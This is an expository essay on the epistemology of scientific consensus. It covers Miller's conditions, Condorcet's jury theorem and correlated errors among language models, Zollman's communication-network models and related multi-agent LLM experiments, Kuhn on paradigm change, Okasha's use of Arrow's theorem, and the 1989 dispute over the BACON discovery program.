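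Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, keeps Tucker's general idea but thinks his conditions are too weak. People with different biases can still end up with the same false belief, each for their own bad reason. Experts may also agree in public for convenience. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own. Miller sets three conditions for inferring that a consensus rests on knowledge:

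1. **Social calibration.** The people who agree use the same basic standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. A United Nations conference on population in 1994 seems to have failed this condition, because its agreed text used phrases such as "reproductive rights" that each delegation could interpret in its own way.
2. **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the community is not ignoring evidence against it.
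3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, funding and interests.

Miller defends the third condition with an imaginary case. Suppose population studies and chemical analyses all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and you then learn that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence is as varied as before, but the funding is now a better explanation of why the studies agree.

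### AIDS and ulcers

The consensus that HIV causes AIDS does well on all three conditions. Laboratories could use the same antibody test, so they agreed on who was infected. People who received infected blood developed the disease, and drugs designed to block the virus kept patients alive. French and American researchers fought over who had discovered the virus but agreed that it caused AIDS.

A few scientists still reject this view, most prominently the biologist Peter Duesberg. Tucker requires complete agreement among the experts, so he would say that there is no consensus. Miller replies that complete agreement is too much to expect of any large group. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it only about 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time.

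The older consensus that stomach acid causes peptic ulcers does worse. It lasted about thirty years from the mid-1950s. Doctors agreed on what an ulcer was, so calibration was not the problem. The evidence was also somewhat varied, since drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, at least for a while, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. But researchers who suspected bacteria kept challenging the consensus, and most of the field dismissed them after an influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the idea. These researchers also had lower status than their opponents. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients took for years, so they had little reason to look for a cure that took one course of antibiotics.

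This verdict is easier to reach with hindsight. A patient in 1975 would have found physicians, physiologists and drug companies in agreement, and would have had to know about the neglected work to doubt them. Miller's second condition matters most in this case and is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

### Relying on consensus and doing without it

The historian Naomi Oreskes defends consensus as a guide for the public. She examined abstracts of scientific papers on "global climate change" and found none that took the sceptical side. She also argued that the theory of human-caused warming deserves this support because it has evidence of several kinds, has made successful predictions, explains what scientists observe and has survived attempts to refute it. Miller objects that the consensus then adds no reason to believe the theory, since a theory with these merits would deserve belief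 even if most scientists rejected it. The objection holds for anyone able to judge the merits, but most people can't, so they need to know whether the experts who can judge them have been persuaded.

Miriam Solomon thinks that science should not aim at consensus. She argues that researchers should divide among rival theories in proportion to each theory's empirical success, and should all agree only when one theory has all the successes, which is rare. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *No Testimonial Route to Consensus* (2012) that people should not adopt an answer simply because the majority holds it, even when mathematics seems to favour doing so.

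Solomon and Oreskes conflict less than they appear to. Solomon mostly asks how researchers should spread their efforts, while Oreskes asks what everyone else should believe in the meantime. Disagreement may be good for research on ulcers, but a doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics.

### Condorcet's theorem

Pettit had in mind a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out Condorcet's assumptions. An odd number of judges choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each judge has the same chance of being right, above one half, and they judge independently. Condorcet proved that the majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of judges and approaches certainty.

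If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority therefore has a 78.4% chance of being right. With eleven such judges, the chance that six or more are right is 92%.

Now suppose that on half of the questions, chosen at random, all eleven judges give one shared answer, which is right 70% of the time. They judge the rest independently. The majority is then right 81% of the time (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 92%).

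| Number of judges | Majority right, all judging independently | Majority right, one shared answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 85% |

Adding more judges can never raise the last column above 85%. Even if the majority were always right when the judges worked independently, those cases would contribute only 50 percentage points, and the cases with shared answers would contribute 35.

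Sharing answers reduces the value of a unanimous verdict even more. Eleven independent judges all answer correctly about 2% of the time and all answer wrongly about twice in a million, so their unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. If they share an answer half the time, nearly every unanimous verdict is a shared answer. A unanimous verdict is then right only 71% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

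In this example, an 8–3 verdict would be better evidence than a unanimous one. The judges can split only when they are judging independently, and the majority is then right 98.6% of the time, according to the formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Real judges do not switch so neatly between copying and independence, so this is not a reason to prefer split votes in general. But the example shows why it matters whether the judges could have disagreed.

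### Errors that language models share

Copies of one model resemble the judges who share answers, because they all have any errors it learned in training. When the model is uncertain, randomness in how it generates text can make the copies answer differently, and a vote will find the answer it gives most often. Adding copies identifies that answer more reliably, but how often the model gives an answer may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

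An operator might hope to avoid this by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

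Random choice is a low standard, since multiple-choice questions include wrong answers meant to tempt, and human candidates fall for the same ones. More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even after allowing for models from the same company. Better models may be converging on the same misconceptions. But some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and good models will "fail" those together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which all four models tested chose D while the official answer was B.

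To find out what a panel of different models is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors, which averaged 0.391. A standard formula then converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent voters:

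effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For this panel, the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The eleven judges who share an answer half the time have a correlation of 0.5, so they are worth only 1.8 votes.

Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, while its best single member was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was some evidence of truth, though far weaker than it would have been if the models were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

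People share errors too, but less than the models do. Kohli's comparable figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison probably overstates the difference somewhat, because the answer key was a human majority vote. Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence that most annotators did not choose. None of the nine models is among today's strongest, though Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect stronger ones to be more independent.

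A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

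Agreement between models seems to be most reliable in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gave four models from different families 530 mathematical problems and never found all four agreeing on a wrong answer. On 198 difficult science questions, all four agreed on an answer marked wrong six times, and at least four of these were real mistakes. In one, every model correctly calculated the energy needed to form a compound but gave it per mole, as chemists usually do, instead of per gram, as the question required.

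### Whether a machine can recognise a human consensus

A machine that cannot supply independent agreement might still be able to report what scientists agree on. One way to find out is to survey them. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries in June 2023. The email, usually from someone at the scientist's own institution, linked to a survey that took about ten seconds. It asked how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with one statement, that science has established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied. By January 2025 the survey network had grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 researchers, according to Linköping University (2025), a member.

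Vickers and colleagues deliberately surveyed physicists and geologists as well as virologists. They argue that a small group of specialists can become an echo chamber, and that a large and varied sample makes it harder for sceptics to claim the respondents were cherry-picked. This partly meets Miller's third condition. But a geologist's opinion about a virus probably comes from the same public sources as everyone else's, so thousands of such replies show how widely scientists accept the claim without adding much evidence that it is true.

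Machines are more useful for reading the published literature, which surveys leave out, than for counting survey replies. Even before language models, Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used an algorithm to detect consensus from clusters in the network of citations between papers. They assumed that a citation usually signals agreement. Critics found different clusters when they separated approving citations from hostile ones, which required people to read the papers. A language model could now do much of that reading.

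In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases. The claims concern protein interactions, gene regulation, planets around other stars and excited states of atomic nuclei. The researchers used the curators' records to label each claim "support" or "refute". For example, they labelled a claim that an object is a planet "refute" if astronomers had published the planet and later found it to be a false positive.

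Reading one paper was a poor way to discover the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the label on 60.3% of the 406 claims in two of the biology databases when it read an abstract that an expert had chosen, and on 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a search engine. It tended to call a claim refuted when it had only failed to find support for it.

Agents that could keep searching did better. Ai and colleagues built one called ProClaim, which stores the facts it extracts in a separate file and notes whether each supports the claim. They compared it with Claude Code and Codex, with all three running the same model.

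| Subject of the claims | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling between proteins | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Molecules and the receptors they bind | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gene regulation | 72% | 82% | 79% |
| Planets around other stars | 66% | 55% | 57% |
| Excited states of nuclei | 52% | 22% | 19% |
| All claims | 73% | 68% | 68% |

The low scores in nuclear physics come mostly from answers of "uncertain", which counted as failures to match. Claude Code answered "uncertain" on 65% of the claims in that field and gave a wrong verdict on only about 13%, nearly the same as ProClaim's 12%.

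The treatment of "uncertain" is also the main weakness of the test. Every claim has a settled label, so an agent is never correct when it reports that experts are divided. An agent that gave a confident verdict on every live controversy could still get a perfect score, even though people would want it largely to tell consensus from controversy. The labels also record what a few curators decided, which can differ from what the field thinks. A better test would include disputed claims and compare the agents' reports with a survey like Vickers's.

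None of this tests whether a machine can tell a sound consensus from an unsound one. An agent could help check some of Miller's conditions by tracing who funded every study behind a claim, or by finding contrary papers that nobody cites. A thorough search might have turned up the neglected work on bacteria and ulcers, but it could not have found out what researchers were afraid to publish.

### When agreement among AI systems would count

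A language model trained on the medical literature of 1975 would presumably have given acid as the cause of ulcers. Its agreement with physicians would have been no better as evidence than the disciples' agreement with their guru, because it had learned the view from them. Today's models are also trained on the literature that people ask them to assess. Their agreement adds evidence only if it rests at least partly on something else, such as a new experiment or an analysis of data that the original researchers did not use. Two copies of one model that analyse samples from different laboratories may therefore provide better evidence than two different models trained on the same papers, though the copies could still make the same error on both samples.

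Other kinds of checks also help. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that uses a symbolic verifier, a program that tests statements by formal logic, when a panel of five language models splits 3–2. This limits how often the verifier has to run, but it misses unanimous mistakes, which are the kind that correlated errors produce. To catch any of these, an operator would have to send a sample of the unanimous verdicts to the verifier too.

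The models' owners matter for the same reason tobacco money did in Miller's example. If models from every large AI company agreed that AI reviewers were reliable enough to replace human ones, the companies' stake in that answer could explain the agreement even if the answer were wrong. The agreement would be more convincing if it included models from developers with no such stake.

The systems do not have to be fully independent, provided somebody has measured how often they agree on falsehoods. Suppose a panel unanimously endorses 60 out of 100 true claims and 6 out of 100 false ones. By Goldman's test its endorsement is evidence, because the panel is ten times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Endorsement would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 91%. A surprising claim that started at 5% would rise only to about 34%, which would justify further experiments but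 not belief.

The measurement should use false claims that experts once found plausible, like the acid theory of ulcers, since any panel can reject an obviously absurd one. But by the time a scientific community has rejected such a claim, the correct answer is in the textbooks that models train on. A developer could avoid this by training models only on text written before the dispute was settled, though there may be too little old text to produce a model as capable as the ones on the panel.

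## How communication within a community shapes what it concludes

The judges in Condorcet's theorem don't communicate, but scientists share results all the time, because a colleague's experiment can save them a year of work. Sharing spreads misleading results as well as sound ones, so a community's conclusion can depend on who hears about which experiments.

### Four researchers and a new treatment

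The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper, studied this with a model that he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works in rounds:

1. Each researcher chooses between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either better or worse.
2. She uses the new treatment only if she thinks it is more likely than not to be better.
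3. She tries her chosen treatment and records the results. Results from the old treatment reveal nothing about the new one.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the researchers she is connected to. Then the next round begins.

A run ends when everyone is almost certain that the new treatment is better, or when everyone has gone back to the old one. In the second case the group is stuck, because nobody is producing evidence that could change anyone's mind.

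Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D try it. It really is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. If she hears about both results, her odds fall to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46, so she gives up. The others started out less confident, so they won't try it either. The chance that C and D both get disappointing results in the first round is 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

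Now suppose the four sit around a table in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from her two neighbors. C and D no longer hear about each other's results.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After two bad results, everyone connected | After two bad results, neighbours only | Neighbours only, after three good results from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
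| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

D knows only about her own bad result, so she carries on. If her next three results are good, B starts using the new treatment as well, and C may then return to it after seeing B's results. But there is a 40% chance that D's next result is also bad, and then this group gives up too. Working alone, she would have only a one in three chance of never giving up, but the fully connected group had no chance once the first results were in.

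### Reliability and speed

Zollman simulated groups of various sizes, running each network 10,000 times. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher has two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone was connected. A ring with one member whose results everyone saw came in between. He then tried every possible network of up to six researchers. The share of possible links that a network had predicted its reliability better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links were more reliable.

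Sparse networks are slower because they delay good information as well as bad. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two, while the five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Zollman doesn't say whether speed or reliability is preferable in general, since a small gain in reliability can require much more time.

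These results depend on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with larger differences. For ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as researchers collected more data per round and as the group grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

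Less communication therefore helps only when the group is small, the data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd for people who are short of evidence to ignore some of it. They also cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some members try to sway the community, as a drug company might, and well-connected groups do better.

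The finding about large groups is encouraging for anyone who can run a thousand AI agents, but it assumes independent errors, which copies of one model are unlikely to make.

### Keeping an option alive

In the example, the group needed someone to keep testing the new treatment for a while. Zollman called the general requirement transient diversity. A community should try several approaches for long enough to learn which is best, and then stop. Limiting communication is one way to achieve this.

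Stubbornness is another. In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which researchers could start with much firmer beliefs. The firmer their beliefs, the less it mattered if everyone heard about an early run of bad luck, and with very firm beliefs the fully connected groups did best. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds, so D's persistence helps the others only if they eventually listen to her.

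Zollman applied the model to peptic ulcers. In 1954, Eddy Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients that found no bacteria living in the stomach, and it turned most of the field against the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that does not show *Helicobacter pylori* well. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but could not get his results published and was eventually fined. If fewer people had read Palmer's paper, or if more had been as stubborn as Lykoudis, medicine might have accepted the bacterial explanation sooner.

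The case fits the model imperfectly, because Palmer's result came from the stain rather than from bad luck. Another thousand biopsies with the same stain would have produced the same result. The field needed someone to use a different method, and a stubborn researcher is useful in such a case only if her stubbornness leads her to try one.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest two better remedies than limiting communication. Researchers can keep testing the less promising option occasionally, or a field can require a minimum amount of data before anyone drops a theory. An operator could instruct AI agents to follow either rule.

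### Debate and voting

Researchers have begun to test how groups of language models behave when they communicate. Their experiments mostly use games and exam questions, which are very different from scientific research.

In a typical debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Yilun Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three copies of an OpenAI model on 100 school mathematics problems. One copy alone got 77% right, a majority vote of the copies got 81%, and debate got 85%. With so few problems, the difference between voting and debate could easily be chance.

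Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li (2025) separated the effects of debate and voting in *Debate or Vote*. Across seven benchmarks, most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate came from the final vote. They also proved that debate does not change the expected number of agents that are right if agents merely shift towards the answers they hear in proportion to how often they hear them.

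In a simplified case, five agents each have an independent 70% chance of being right. A majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they instead keep adopting the answer of a randomly chosen member until they all agree, the final answer is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single agent's, because every agent's first answer is equally likely to be the one that takes over.

Debate can beat voting only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. In mathematics they often are, since an agent can recheck a step that another agent disputes. The researchers in Zollman's model have an advantage over agents debating an exam question, because they collect new data in each round while the agents only reread one another's answers.

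His trade-off has a parallel in teams of LLM agents. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams answering multiple-choice exam questions did best with a moderate number of links between agents. Too many links let errors spread through the team, and too few kept good ideas from spreading.

### Copying the neighbours

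Whether debate is useful also depends on when agents defer to others. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which agents tended to change their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed highly confident. This would be sensible if confidence tracked accuracy, but it did not among the AI reviewers at Agents4Science.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) measured copying in a search game that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts devised for people. Sixteen players look for the highest point on a hidden landscape, a grid of 101 by 101 cells. In each of 15 rounds, every player picks a cell, learns its height, and sees what three neighbours have picked and found. Each player tries to maximise the total height of their own picks. In this study, all sixteen players were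 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and they played 480 games on eight networks.

An agent's first pick was the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so sixteen agents learned no more from their first picks than one would have. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents to choose their first cell at random, the average height per pick rose by 9.4 points on a scale of 100. Changing the network made a difference of less than 3 points.

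| Players | Picks close to a neighbour's last pick | Correlation between copying and score | Average distance between players at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, usual start | 77% | 0.25 | 2–3 cells |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 0.42 | 2–3 cells |
| Two specialised search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2–3 cells |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | 10 cells |

The copying rates are hard to interpret because a player who stays put beside a neighbour also counts as copying. The correlations between copying and performance are more informative. Agents that copied more did only slightly better, which suggests that they often followed their neighbours with little regard for how well those neighbours were doing. With the usual start, the agents found a cell at or near the summit in only 25% to 54% of games, depending on the landscape. The search programs, given the same information,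 did so in 91% to 99% of games.

Zollman's model predicts part of this. It starts with researchers who hold different beliefs, and a group of copies that all begin in the same place has no diversity to preserve. The game is a weaker test of the model's predictions about networks. Every player has three neighbours in all eight networks, which differ only in how many steps separate the players, and a pick gives the exact height of a cell, so there are no unlucky results to spread. With a random start, networks with shorter paths gave higher total scores, as they had for people, but the advantage had vanished by the final round, as one would expect if connections mainly made the group faster. He and colleagues found no sign that longer paths helped on harder landscapes.

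Agents' interests may matter more than the network connecting them. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied which agents could see one another's past moves in a set of games. This made a significant difference in every game where the agents' interests conflicted, but not in games where they were aligned. Research agents from one company may have aligned interests, while those from rival companies may have conflicting ones.

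### Conventions that nobody chose

Scientists also agree on things that have no right answer, such as which name to use for a new enzyme. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language models can reach this kind of agreement without instruction. They repeatedly paired agents at random within populations of 24 to 200. Each agent chose a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched or lost points if they did not. The agents remembered only their own recent encounters, and nobody told them they were part of a larger group. Whole populations still settled on one name. They also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start.

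Agents that always insisted on another name could then overturn the convention if there were enough of them. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people.

In those populations any agent could meet any other, but Passaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. They used a table of how likely each of four language models was to choose one of two words after each possible set of five encounters, rather than running a model for each agent. For three of the models, agents on sparser networks took longer to agree, up to twelve times as long, which matches Zollman's result on speed. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won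 most runs on every network. But with GPT-4o, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5% of runs when everyone could meet, and lost in at least 94.5% when each agent had only four neighbours.

The position of the stubborn agents mattered even more. On the most unequal network, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Stubbornness helps in Zollman's model because evidence eventually decides between the options, but a naming game has no evidence, so stubborn agents can win whatever they promote. If the agents in a scientific community settled questions of fact this way, one operator could very easily control what the community concludes.

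Agreement is not inevitable. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), networked agents had typically narrowed to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had reached a single convention.

### Millions of agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied whether taking part changes the agents, when the network had about 2.6 million of them. To measure how similar two posts were, they used software that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

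For agents with at least ten posts, Li and colleagues compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second half. The agents changed only modestly, in no common direction, and were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as towards it. The researchers then checked whether agents wrote more posts like their popular ones and fewer like their unpopular ones. The results were almost the same as when they shuffled the votes at random. Finally, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on. They call this "interaction without influence".

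They also found that no agents stayed influential for long. Passaro and colleagues cite other work that describes Moltbook's communities as highly hierarchical. Both could be right if a few agents are always at the top but others soon replace them.

The study is large, but it measures what agents post about, not what they believe. An agent that a user has set up to write about gardening may keep doing so however persuasive its neighbours are. The tests also used shuffled votes and random posts as baselines rather than a human forum, where many people also ignore their critics.

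Zollman's model does not describe such a population, because the agents in it always learn from their neighbours' results. If the agents on Moltbook were testing treatments and responded to evidence as little as they seem to respond to comments, their diversity would be permanent, and D could keep getting good results without anyone joining her. Agents don't always behave like this. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were working on the same benchmark and could use each other's findings, whereas an agent on Moltbook usually has no task that another agent's post would help it finish.

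## Paradigm change and whether a machine could carry it out

The researchers in Zollman's model disagree about whether a new treatment works, but they all measure success the same way. Thomas Kuhn thought that in the largest scientific disputes, rival groups lack even this shared measure, because they disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them.

### From phlogiston to oxygen

Kuhn called research within an accepted paradigm normal science. Researchers take the basic theory for granted and work on the puzzles it leaves. Many mid-eighteenth-century chemists worked this way with Georg Ernst Stahl's theory that anything that burns gives off a substance called phlogiston. Strong heating turns many metals into a powder, called a calx, and chemists explained this as the metal losing its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston, turns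 it back into metal. A single theory therefore explained burning, rusting and smelting.

An anomaly is a result that the paradigm gives no reason to expect. For example, a metal gets heavier when it becomes a calx, although on Stahl's theory it loses something. Chemists had known of examples for more than a century, but few thought weight mattered enough to worry about. In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed by careful weighing that many metals gain weight this way. The same year Antoine Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus also gain weight when they burn, and suspected that they were absorbing air.

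A field is in crisis when an anomaly goes unsolved for so long that researchers start changing the theory in incompatible ways. Kuhn remarked that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as chemists studying gases. Some chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

In August 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned brightly. He thought the gas was air without its usual phlogiston, so it could absorb more phlogiston than ordinary air could. He described the experiment to Lavoisier in Paris that October. Over the next few years, Lavoisier came to see the gas as a separate substance that combines with things when they burn, and he named it oxygen.

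A revolution replaces the paradigm itself. Lavoisier attacked phlogiston openly in 1785, and two years later he and three allies, including Guyton, published a new system of chemical names. The calx of mercury became mercury oxide, so students who learned the names learned the theory too. Most leading chemists had accepted Lavoisier's theory by the mid-1790s, but Priestley was still defending phlogiston when he died in 1804.

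### Five values that can conflict

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing such changes to mob psychology. He answered them in "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", a 1973 lecture that he published in 1977. He said that scientists share at least five standards for a good theory. It should be accurate, simple, and consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should also have scope, meaning that it explains more than the observations it was built for, and be fruitful, meaning that it leads researchers to new findings.

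Kuhn argued that these standards guide scientists' choices but do not determine them. Two chemists can disagree about how to apply one standard, or about which matters more when two conflict. Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained the weights, which phlogiston theorists had barely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory held that all metals contain phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Lavoisier's theory did not explain this. A chemist who thought the subject was about the qualities of substances could reasonably call the phlogiston theory more accurate.

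He also thought the disagreement was useful. If all scientists followed one formula, they would all switch theories at once. With a lenient formula, they would abandon good theories for every attractive novelty, and with a strict one, nobody would work on a new theory long enough to develop it. Scientists who weigh the standards differently spread the risk, much as researchers competing for credit do in Kitcher's model.

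### Arrow's theorem applied to theories

Kuhn held that there is no single correct formula for choosing theories. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that the problem may be worse, because there may be no acceptable formula at all. He treated each standard as a voter who ranks the rival theories, then applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. A formula has to turn the separate rankings into one overall ranking without cycles, and Arrow's theorem sets four conditions:

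- **Unrestricted domain.** The formula works whatever rankings the standards produce.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every standard ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two theories depends only on how the standards rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single standard always decides the result regardless of the others.

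Arrow proved that no formula meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. Majority voting shows how things go wrong. Suppose that three standards score theories X, Y and Z out of ten:

| Standard | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Simplicity | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Scope | 6 | 3 | 8 |

X beats Y on accuracy and scope, Y beats Z on accuracy and simplicity, and Z beats X on simplicity and scope. If the formula uses only the order within each row, every theory loses to another by two standards to one, so none is best.

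Okasha takes his solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Arrow's voters only rank the options. A formula can escape the theorem if it also uses how much better one theory is than another and can compare a gain on one standard with a gain on another. In the example, it could add up the scores, which gives X 19, Z 18 and Y 17. Statisticians do something similar when they choose between models by measuring how well each fits the data and subtracting a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

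Adding up scores assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same as a point of simplicity. If simplicity counts double, Y has 26, Z has 24 and X has 23, so the order reverses. Richer comparisons therefore avoid Arrow's impossibility result but bring back Kuhn's original problem, because many formulas are workable and scientists disagree about the weights.

Michael Morreau (2015) objected that the first of Arrow's conditions is too demanding. A theory's simplicity is fixed, so simplicity can rank these three theories in only one way, and a formula need not handle rankings that could never occur. The objection works less well for accuracy, since new experiments can change which theory is more accurate.

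A machine could apply any set of weights more consistently than people do, but somebody would still have to choose the weights. A revolution also needs someone to propose a rival theory first.

### The 1989 dispute over BACON

In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued in *Social Studies of Science* that computers had refuted the strong programme, David Bloor's version of the sociology of scientific knowledge. The strong programme looks for social causes behind true beliefs as well as false ones. Slezak pointed out that Herbert Simon's discovery program BACON had no colleagues, career or politics, yet derived famous laws from data. If a program without a society could find these laws, he argued, their content could not depend on social causes.

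BACON's first version found Kepler's third law from the distances (D) and orbital periods (P) of three imaginary planets. It multiplied and divided columns by the rules described earlier until one of them was constant:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes the program's authors as admitting that they contrived these figures to fit the law exactly. A later version used realistic figures for six planets and allowed for some noise. But even those figures depended on an earlier revolution. Observations determined the planets' relative distances from the sun in Copernicus's system but not in Ptolemy's, which put the earth at the centre, so Kepler could fill in the column for D only because he had already accepted the new paradigm.

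Harry Collins replied to Slezak in the same issue, and Augustine Brannigan, whose reading of Mendel's case came up earlier, also took part. Collins restated his objection in 2011, writing that BACON did only the calculation in the middle of Kepler's work. A scientist also has to separate data from noise before the calculation and judge afterwards what her contemporaries will find credible. His example is Robert Millikan, who measured the charge on the electron by watching oil drops and left out some drops that did not fit his view that charge comes in whole units. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft had measurements that seemed to show smaller charges. Collins says we don't know what a program like BACON would have produced from both men's complete data.

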